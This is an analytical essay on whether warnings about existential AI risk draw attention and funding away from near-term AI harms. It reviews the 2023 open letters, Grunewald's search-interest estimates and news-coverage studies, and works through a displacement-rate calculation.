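# Does Attention to Long-Term AI Risks Come at the Expense of Near-Term Ones?

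## The claim that long-term AI risks crowd out near-term ones

The near-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are harms from systems in use now or soon, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, job loss, surveillance, and harm to people who confide in chatbots. The long-term risks are catastrophic or existential dangers from more capable AI, where "existential" covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The complaint that attention to long-term risks comes at the expense of near-term ones is known as the distraction argument. Critics have made it for years, and more loudly since prominent researchers and executives signed open letters about advanced AI in 2023.

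The two lines correspond roughly to two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, and its main venues are two annual conferences that began in 2018. AI safety works on making advanced AI reliable and controllable, historically out of concern about catastrophe. It has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and circulates much of its work as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the two fields as struggling over scarce resources, including attention, public awareness and funding. Little of that struggle appears in the research itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model grade about 3,500 papers from both fields. It placed 95.4% in the class that does not engage with the other field and rated only 32 papers as openly confrontational. A paper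 that doesn't engage with the other field need not be hostile to it, since most papers are simply about something else. The dispute has mostly taken place in open letters, press coverage and social media posts.

### Why the labels fit badly

People use "near-term" and "long-term" to draw several distinctions at once. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) identifies four: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects reach society, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A typical near-term issue involves today's systems and effects that are immediate and fairly well understood. A typical long-term issue involves far more advanced systems and effects that are distant, speculative and very large. Many problems mix the two. For example, biased algorithms already in use could entrench inequality for generations.

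This confusion has led people to respond to claims their opponents did not make. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are inaccurate, because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and loss of control over AI may do serious harm within a decade. Many who stress the "long-term" risks expect them within years. The paper also notes that "near-term" can imply that people working on those problems are short-sighted, while "long-term" can suggest farsightedness.

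People still argue in terms of "near-term" and "long-term" risks, but the totals for each depend on how the person counting classifies ambiguous cases. Prunkl and Whittlestone, for instance, give autonomous weapons as an example of a near-term issue, but these weapons also appear in scenarios of mass death.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

A compact recent version appears in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025): an overriding focus on improbable but enormous risks diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that are already happening, and that fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went further and reconstructed the argument formally. Their materials were mostly journalism and blog posts, including an editorial in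 *Nature*, because they found little academic writing that developed it. Their version runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. (a) It increases hype and investment. (b) Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation. (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. (d) Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
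2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so Swoboda and colleagues test the premises by asking whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They add that some of the money could fund work on current problems. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, whose industries played down their risks. The evidence they find that companies' framing of AI risks crowds out near-term concerns is limited,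 and they give a counterexample in which Google took an image generator offline over biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Among politicians, they cite California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They object to the second premise, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum and that talk of extinction might even raise interest in other AI risks. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxicity from training data could be a priority on one view of what makes AI dangerous and ineffective on another.

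Their verdict is that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". That seems right about the evidence critics had offered, but the evidence on the other side is not much stronger. Much of it consists of single episodes. The rest comes largely from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and a topic can grow while growing less than it otherwise would have. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models.)

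The reconstruction also has a gap, because it traces the damage through hype, executives, companies and legislators, and none of these is necessary. If a newspaper's only AI reporter spends a week on extinction, that reporter can't spend the week on something else.

The simpler mechanism is competition for limited resources, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues described in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023). All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot consider every risk at once, and funding has to go to the problems that society picks as priorities. Attention is also finite, and it concentrates on a few topics because people take cues from each other about what to attend to. A warning can therefore draw the attention of people it hasn't persuaded, because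 they look where everyone else is looking.

They also worry that policies designed for long-term risks may not suit near-term ones. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the aim is to prevent a runaway system, but it might hinder transparency or efforts to break up monopolies. They concede, however, that the extinction debate draws policymakers and the public towards AI safety, and that some of the research it inspires, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, is useful immediately.

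The weakest step in Richards and colleagues' *Noema* essay is the claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known risks but "the converse is not true". Limited attention does not justify this asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on runaway AI. The claim depends on their separate belief that any path to extinction would pass through checkpoints where people could intervene, and that dealing with present problems such as AI-driven manipulation would help close those paths off.

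AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that works on AI accountability, explains the loss differently. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized attention superintelligence gets. They grant that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but they think this breaks down once people treat existential risks as categorically more important. They trace that view largely to expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. By that reasoning, even a 1% chance of affecting virtually endless future generations outweighs anything that affects only people alive now.

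For Loi and colleagues, the problem is less the shortage of resources than the rule for dividing them. A funder who ranked causes strictly by this rule could double its budget and still give present harms very little. The claim is therefore narrower than it may look, since it applies where someone with money or power follows such a rule. Some funders may do so, but probably few newspaper editors do.

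### Attention as a scarce resource

The idea behind all of these versions is older than the AI debate. In a 1971 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon compared information to rabbits. A world with many rabbits is short of lettuce because the rabbits eat it, and information uses up its recipients' attention in much the same way. The more information there is, the greater the need to decide how to allocate attention. Simon also observed that most of the burden falls on the recipient, so a website that can add articles for almost nothing does not give its readers more time to read them.

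Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, used scarcity to model how public concerns come and go. Problems compete in "public arenas", such as the news media, and each arena has a finite carrying capacity. A problem needs sustained drama to stay in an arena, which gives extinction an obvious advantage over a flawed credit-scoring system. The arenas are also linked, and feedback between them drives a problem's growth. Alarm about extinction in the news media might therefore lead legislatures to take up AI as a whole, including its near-term harms, or to take up only the risk of extinction.

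The communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu stated the strict version of the crowding-out argument in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), which treated public agenda-setting as a zero-sum game in which any new issue displaces others. A network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Cable channels and newsletters were adding to the supply of news, but Zhu thought they did not increase how much audiences could hold in mind. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they averaged no more than four or five.

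Zhu then tested the theory on three issues that dominated American polls between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. Zhu compared weekly counts of stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three evening newscasts with the share of people naming each issue as the country's most important problem. News about the deficit drew away people who had been worried about the war, and vice versa. But concern about the recession rose with coverage of the other two issues, probably because reporters kept speculating about what a war or a deficit would do to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, though two of the four were not statistically significant, and assumed in the model that the three issues competed only with one another.

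*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) reached a similar conclusion over a much longer period, using American polls from 1958 to 2020. It found that the public agenda was "essentially competitive", though some pairs of issues cooperated, and that this balance did not change.

Unlike war and the deficit, however, deepfakes and runaway AI are both stories about AI. The evidence on closely related topics is thin and mixed. Zhu mentions research by Hertog and colleagues in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. But in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park studied four months of tweets, blogs and online news after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, and found that attention to the government and attention to another target of blame displaced each other within the same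 story. General theory does not settle which of these patterns AI follows.

### Where else the attention could come from

Even if warnings about extinction attract a lot of new attention, it could come at the expense of topics other than near-term AI harms.

The total attention given to AI might grow. A newspaper that hires two more technology reporters can run more stories on both sets of risks, and a legislature that sets up an AI committee has more hours for both. People's time is still finite, so more attention to AI usually means less for other subjects. Richards and colleagues feared this too, and named climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. That would be a real loss, but not the one in the distraction argument, and someone who cares about algorithmic bias might even benefit.

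Attention to one AI risk might also draw attention to another, as news of war did for the recession. Someone who visits a news site because of a headline about extinction may also read an article on facial recognition. The two agendas would then be complementary, meaning that more attention to one raises the amount or value of attention to the other. This differs from the claim that the total pool of attention grows, because an unrelated event, such as the release of a popular product, could increase attention to both topics without either helping the other.

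People on the safety side have the opposite complaint, which is heard less often. Bristow and colleagues report their worry that dealing only with the harms that AI ethics studies may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Anyone who argues that long-term risks crowd out near-term ones because attention is scarce has to accept that the reverse could also happen. A legislature that spends its session on deepfakes, for example, may have no time left for catastrophic risk.

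### The displacement rate

What separates these possibilities is how much near-term topics lose compared with what would have happened without the warnings. Let N be the number of articles on near-term risks in some period and L the number on long-term risks. Then

displacement rate = (N without the warnings − N with them) ÷ (L with them − L without them)

The numerator is the near-term coverage lost, and the denominator is the long-term coverage gained. A rate of 1 means that each extra long-term article displaced one near-term article. At 0 the extra articles displaced none, and below 0 near-term coverage grew as well. The rate can also exceed 1, if editors who start covering extinction lose interest in other AI topics. The same rate can be calculated for dollars or hours of committee time. Swapping N and L, and replacing the extinction warnings with a campaign about bias, gives a rate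 for the safety side's complaint that near-term risks crowd out long-term ones.

An invented example shows why the comparison matters. It assumes that no article counts under both headings.

| | All AI articles | Near-term (N) | Long-term (L) | Other AI topics | Near-term share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% |
| After the warnings | 200 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50% |
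| Same later period, had there been no warnings | 180 | 110 | 10 | 60 | 61% |

The right comparison is between the second row and the third, where near-term coverage would have reached 110 articles. The displacement rate is therefore (110 − 100) ÷ (40 − 10), or one third. Comparing the second row with the first doesn't answer the question, because someone could dismiss the distraction argument by citing the rise in near-term coverage from 60 articles to 100, or defend it by citing the fall in the near-term share from 60% to 50%.

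Long-term coverage gained 30 articles, 10 of which replaced near-term ones, so total AI coverage was 20 articles higher than it would otherwise have been. If the newspaper had a fixed number of pages, those 20 replaced articles on sport, climate or something else unrelated to AI. Total AI coverage can therefore grow while near-term risks and subjects outside AI both lose some coverage.

The shortcuts can give badly wrong answers. Using the "before" row in the formula in place of the missing one gives a rate of (60 − 100) ÷ (40 − 5), or about −1.1, which looks like strong complementarity. Measured by share, near-term topics lost 10 percentage points while long-term topics gained 15, which suggests a rate of two thirds.

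Nobody can observe the third row, so a researcher has to estimate it, perhaps by projecting earlier trends or by looking at countries or outlets that the warnings hardly reached. Estimating it is harder because a near-term story might fade after a year even with no rival. *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991) argues that a model of the public agenda needs both competition between issues and cyclical change in attention to them. A small error in the estimate can also reverse the conclusion. If near-term coverage without the warnings would have been 95 articles instead of 110, the rate in the example is minus one sixth, which means the warnings increased near-term coverage. Counting articles that discuss both kinds of risk under both headings also lowers the measured rate.

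### Whether displacement would be justified

How much displacement occurs is an empirical question, though a hard one to answer. Whether that displacement is bad is a separate question, and people constantly confuse the two. Someone could accept that extinction warnings substantially reduce coverage of near-term harms and still think the warnings are well worth it, or find no displacement at all and still object that the money and effort behind the warnings were wasted.

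If one is willing to put values on articles, and each extra long-term article displaces a third of a near-term one, the swap is worth making when the long-term article does more good than that third, leaving aside whatever it displaced outside AI. How much good it does depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and whether the article makes any difference to it. The two sides disagree widely about the likelihood. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They compare the case for prioritising it to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation, however small, is reason enough to believe in God. They also point out that societies spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, though an asteroid strike is a known existential risk. People who think the danger from AI is substantial, and perhaps only years away, will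 not find the asteroid a good comparison.

Better estimates of the probability would narrow that disagreement but would not end the one with Loi and colleagues, who reject the method of weighing. On the rights-based view they favour, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of somebody's basic rights. A person wrongly refused a job by a biased system has a claim to redress, and the existence of a larger danger does not weaken it, so on this view a low displacement rate would be a weak defence.

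## The extinction warnings of 2023 and interest in near-term harms

Between March and June 2023, existential risk from AI went from a specialist concern to one that the heads of leading AI companies publicly endorsed. Those months are an obvious place to check whether long-term risks draw attention away from near-term harms, because attention to long-term risks rose quickly and critics complained at the time that near-term harms were being neglected as a result.

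### The warnings and the replies

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of "loss of control of our civilization", but also of propaganda and lost jobs. Its proposals included watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

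The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The paper's listed authors did not welcome the citation and replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded after Google forced her out. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, which they had made themselves in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. They said the letter ignored three ongoing harms: exploited workers and stolen data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This criticism was partly unfair because the letter did cover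 synthetic media, but it did not mention exploited workers or discrimination.

The Future of Life Institute answered the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called present harms such as discrimination and misinformation "deeply concerning" and described the two sets of problems as "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also cited the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act, among other measures. This is a good answer to the accusation that the institute didn't care about present harms, but a weaker answer to the distraction argument, because people who care about both kinds of harm can still publish a letter that changes what other people talk about.

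On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research laid the groundwork for current AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he warned of convincing fakes and lost jobs as well as machines that might become smarter than people. Two days later he told a conference that humanity's survival was under threat. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, quoted an angry response from Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and formerly led Google's AI ethics team. She said Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Hinton said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Fast Company Middle East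 put this remark to another critic in an interview.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the shortest and best-known warning on 30 May. Hinton signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its single sentence said that reducing the danger of extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority", like other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). But the statement itself, which was the part people would quote, mentioned no near-term harms.

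A week later Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, wrote that people trying to ward off doomsday "currently command the public A.I. narrative". In late June the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

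By the end of the year, Grunewald (2023) had quoted nine versions of the complaint that extinction warnings distract from current harms in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said that people were using a "ghost story" to "hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, known for documenting racial bias in facial recognition, said more specifically that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

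Some of the complaints came from the industry. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that talk of extinction was harmful to practical policy work. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, worried that speculative predictions would crowd out more immediate challenges. No leader from Meta had signed the May statement. Some technology companies seem not to have seen a benefit in talk of an all-powerful machine, although the editors of *Nature* suggested that such talk is good for them.

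### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price thought the editorial broke a basic rule of risk management. He and Matthew Connelly called it a "serious failure of judgement" in *Nature and the machines*, an early version of the reply written in July 2023. The rule, as Price (2024) explains in *Big bang, low bar*, is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room, for example, accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one does so much harm.

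Price then asked how improbable an AI catastrophe would have to be before people could set it aside. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price offered that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. The burden of proof therefore falls mainly on those who want to dismiss extinction, because they have to be almost certain it won't happen, while those who want it taken seriously only have to show that it isn't wildly improbable. Price thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise for such certainty, especially when some of the field's leading scientists disagreed with them.

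One objection is that a rule like this would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, but replies that experts have given probabilities for an AI disaster that are far from tiny.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that extinction is not worth discussing at all, but it is less useful against the distraction argument. Price's rule covers when to take a risk seriously, not how much attention the risk should get, and it works best where false alarms do little harm. Whittaker and Buolamwini were saying that this alarm was harmful because it took attention away from people with documented injuries. Price grants that time and money are finite and recommends that one community deal with both sets of risks, but does not try to measure whether the warnings had diverted anyone.

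### Grunewald's test

Grunewald tried to test whether attention to long-term risks comes at the expense of near-term ones. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those focused on current harms. He complained that both sides kept asserting the answer without checking the evidence. He looked at government policy, including the American executive order of October 2023, at grants to AI ethics organisations, and at two measures of public interest: Google searches and followers on Twitter (now X).

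The search data started on 1 January 2022, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. He chose 14 search topics: four subjects, five researchers and advocates known for their work on near-term harms, and five organisations. He wanted to know whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in each topic, and by how much.

Since a surge of interest in AI could lift both, his causal model includes general interest in AI as a separate cause. Written as linear equations, with G for general interest in AI, X for interest in existential risk and Y for interest in the near-term topic, it looks like this:

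X = aG + u

Y = bX + cG + v

u and v stand for everything else that affects X and Y, and b is the effect he wanted to estimate. The model requires u and v to be independent of each other. If they are, then among periods with the same general interest in AI, any remaining link between X and Y must come from the effect of X on Y.

The table gives his estimates of b. All values are in standard deviations, which measure how much a series typically varies. An effect of −0.3 means that when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation, interest in the topic falls by 0.3 standard deviations. This is a fairly weak effect, about the distance between the 50th and 62nd percentiles. The last column compares search interest after the warnings with interest between the launch of ChatGPT and the warnings.

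| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
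| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Deborah Raji | −0.1 | −0.38 to 0.10 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 0.0 | −0.26 to 0.17 | −0.2 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | −0.1 | −0.36 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Partnership on AI | −0.1 | −0.30 to 0.03 | +1.0 |

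For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with a small gain, a small loss or no effect. For the other four, interest in existential risk seems to have raised interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, and lowered interest in copyright and AI ethics. Grunewald names only copyright as a possible exception to his finding of no harm, but the whole interval for AI ethics is also below zero, though only just.

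The only two clear gains in interest were for critics, and the only two clear losses were for subjects they study. Perhaps the warnings made people curious about the critics but not about those subjects. Four estimates are weak evidence for this explanation, though, and the estimate for algorithmic bias does not fit it.

The last column looks better for Grunewald's side, because interest rose for 11 of the 14 topics, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in copyright rose the most, yet copyright also had the most negative estimated effect, so on his model interest in it would have risen further without them. Grunewald acknowledges this limitation and lists three possible explanations for the rises: interest in existential risk doesn't affect interest in these topics, it had already faded too much to affect it, or it did reduce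 it but something else increased it by more.

Twitter follower counts showed a similar pattern. Grunewald plotted how many followers AI ethics advocates had gained since just before ChatGPT came out. The growth did not slow during or after the spring of 2023, and seems to have sped up. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers during the warnings or soon after.

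### What could bias the estimates

Grunewald calls the search evidence weak, since there are probably causes that his model leaves out. In the linear version it is possible to write down how much they matter:

estimate ≈ b + (covariance of u and v) ÷ (variance of u)

The second term is zero only if u and v are unrelated. If some hidden cause raises interest in both existential risk and a near-term topic, the term is positive and the estimate is too high. Suppose the true effect on searches for algorithmic bias was a small decrease, −0.1, and hidden causes added 0.3. Grunewald would still have found the +0.2 that he reported.

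The release of GPT-4, eight days before the date on the pause letter, is an obvious candidate, since someone unsettled by it might have looked up both extinction and bias. The statistical model removes this effect only as far as searches about AI in general capture it. Long-run growth in interest causes a similar problem, because two series that both rise for two years will look related even if they aren't. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes search data on AI, warns in *Google Trends Data* that users may need to remove such trends before analysing the series over time.

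Grunewald's estimate is also biased in the opposite direction, because it holds general interest in AI constant on the assumption that interest in existential risk does not affect it. But the warnings very likely led some people to read about AI for the first time, and some of them may have gone on to read about near-term harms. The estimate leaves out this effect, which is one of the main ways the two agendas could be complementary, so it may miss a real benefit.

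Broad search terms are another problem. Most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI, and Grunewald calls the term fairly uninformative. The copyright result, which is the strongest evidence for displacement in his table, is therefore also among the least reliable. Even "AI" is ambiguous, so the OECD had to filter out people looking for the design program Adobe Illustrator.

Names are more precise, but they measure interest in a person, which may not be interest in near-term harms. Bender and her co-authors were in the news in March 2023 partly because the Future of Life Institute had cited them, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. By the end of the year Bender was on *Time* magazine's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, according to her biography on Bender and Hanna's website. The warnings may well have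 made her better known. But someone who looks her up or follows her on Twitter to find out why she thinks the extinction debate is nonsense is still following that debate, and may never read about exploited workers.

The data also cover only a short period after the extinction statement. Grunewald published less than seven months later, on 21 December 2023, and interest in existential risk had already fallen from its peak. If displacement works slowly, through the topics that editors assign or students choose, it would hardly have begun by then. The data cover nearly two years in total but contain only one big wave of warnings, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

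Grunewald's check on the method is not very reassuring either. He ran the same model on people known for their work on AI safety, for whom the effect of interest in existential risk ought to be clearly positive. It was +0.3 for Stuart Russell, +0.2 for Max Tegmark, +0.1 for both Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano. Most of these estimates are positive, as expected. But the effect was smaller for Yudkowsky than for Bender, which is odd even allowing for the different scales of each series, because Yudkowsky had called for a shutdown of AI development in *Time* during the same weeks.

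The results cannot give a displacement rate in any case, because they are in standard deviations rather than numbers of searches. A loss of 0.3 standard deviations for a term as common as "copyright" could be far more searches than a gain of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League.

The data make it unlikely that the extinction warnings caused interest in near-term harms to collapse. If they had, searches for the people and organisations working on those harms would probably have fallen, but searches for most of them rose. The warnings could still have modestly reduced or increased interest.

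Nobody seems to have repeated the test on later data, which have problems of their own. According to the LessWrong post *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August, and returned to their earlier trend the next day. One reader suggested that the cause was a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI that opened on 6 June, but the dates don't fit well. Public interest rarely drops so suddenly, so automated searches or a change in how Google counts seem more likely, though this is a guess. A researcher using data from those two months could mistake the spike for a rise in public concern.

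### Whether the dispute is really about the size of the risks

Grunewald also looked for a parallel in environmental policy, asking whether climate change had distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. He cites an air pollution expert who doubts that it did, because rich countries took up climate change after bringing their air pollution under control and poor countries never forgot about theirs. Grunewald adds, however, that pollution could have fallen even if climate change had been a distraction.

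Grunewald eventually came to think that the argument about distraction was not very important. He thinks the two sides disagree about how large the risks are, and that critics of the extinction warnings object because they think the danger is unreal or unknowable. He would therefore rather contrast grounded risks with speculative ones than current risks with future ones. If everyone agreed on the probabilities, he argues, the quarrel over distraction would end, because a substantial risk of extinction would obviously deserve a large place in policy debates and a minuscule one would deserve none.

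This is largely why the debate is so heated. People rarely call a danger a distraction if they believe in it. But those who are convinced that biased and runaway AI systems are both serious threats have the most reason to ask whether a campaign against one will set back work on the other, and by how much.

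## News coverage of AI risks from 2022 to autumn 2026

Search interest depends on millions of people, but a much smaller group of editors and producers decides how much news space each AI risk gets. That space is also more limited than search, because people can look up both "algorithmic bias" and "AI extinction", but a newspaper has only one front page and a news bulletin only one opening story. If warnings about long-term risks displace near-term topics anywhere, the news is a likely place for that to happen.

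### How much coverage existential risk gets

The largest count is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "general artificial intelligence", and found 1.2 million articles in English from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept those from national news outlets that had been rated for political bias and tried to download the text. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three quarters of the downloads, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. American outlets published 43% of them.

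GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, did most of the reading. It first picked out 32,439 articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad. It then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, producing 47,731 sentences from 16,312 articles. Finally, it sorted the sentences into categories that two of the researchers had developed by labelling 1,060 of the sentences by hand. The researchers reported results only for the six broad categories that the model identified accurately enough.

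| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Harm to mental health, over-reliance on AI |
| Content safety | 8.29% | Child abuse material, deepfake pornography, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.24% | Extinction, loss of control over AI |
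| Environmental | 1.86% | Energy and water use, mining |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article could mention several kinds of risk. Existential risks ranked fifth of the six. Their share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. They ranked fifth in Europe too, behind content safety at 11.5%, although the paper's discussion section lists them as fourth there. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). Allaham and colleagues concluded that news coverage focused more on tangible, present risks than on what public figures said about superintelligence.

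These figures allow a rough estimate of how much coverage near-term topics could have lost. Existential risks appeared in about 1,180 articles. Suppose that none of those articles would have existed without the warnings, that none mentioned any other risk, and that each replaced one article about another AI risk. Without the warnings, other risks would then have had about 8% more articles. That loss would be real but fairly small, and it could be larger only if, on average, each article replaced more than one about other AI risks.

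Existential risk ranked fifth of six, but this makes it look more marginal than it was, because the categories above it combine several topics. Privacy alone appeared in 13.6% of the articles and discrimination in 13.0%. In the small sample of 1,060 sentences that the researchers labelled by hand, 140 were about economic risks, 38 about existential risks (extinction and loss of control), 37 about discrimination and bias, 20 about mental and emotional harm, and 2 about harm to children.

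The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper's appendix, also define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, with a focus on fairness, accountability and transparency. The definition of the ethics category just above is almost identical, so someone probably pasted the wrong text. The mistake may not have mattered much, since GPT-4o found 95% of the sentences that the researchers had labelled existential, and the researchers agreed with 75% of its existential labels. It apparently relied on the category's name. Those error rates suggest that 7.24% is somewhat too high, but GPT-4o overcounted the four larger categories by similar margins.

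The same team's other study, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covers the same period in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It sorts the risks in 12,385 articles into seven categories from MIT's AI risk repository. In most of these countries, the two most common categories were near-term harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 25.1% (Israel) to 44.6% (South Africa) of articles, and malicious use of AI appeared in 31.1% (the United States) to 38.6% (Australia).

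The seven categories don't include a separate one for existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", together with ordinary malfunctions. This category appeared in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, but these figures don't measure the share of coverage that went to catastrophic risk. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets covered topics such as how easily people could get round ChatGPT's guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind.

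### Before and after ChatGPT

Both of these studies pool nearly three years of articles, so they can't show whether near-term topics lost space as long-term ones gained it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the six months after. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose about sixfold, from 132 articles to 842, though the rise is described as tenfold in the abstract. The researchers found the articles with Google's search engine, which may favour recent ones, so the true rise could be smaller.

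Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. The term appeared in about 1.9% of the articles in both periods, or 15 articles before ChatGPT and 100 after. Long-term topics therefore got several times more coverage, but their share of the total didn't grow. AGI is only a rough stand-in for long-term risk, because reporters can write about extinction without using the term, and articles that use it don't always mention danger.

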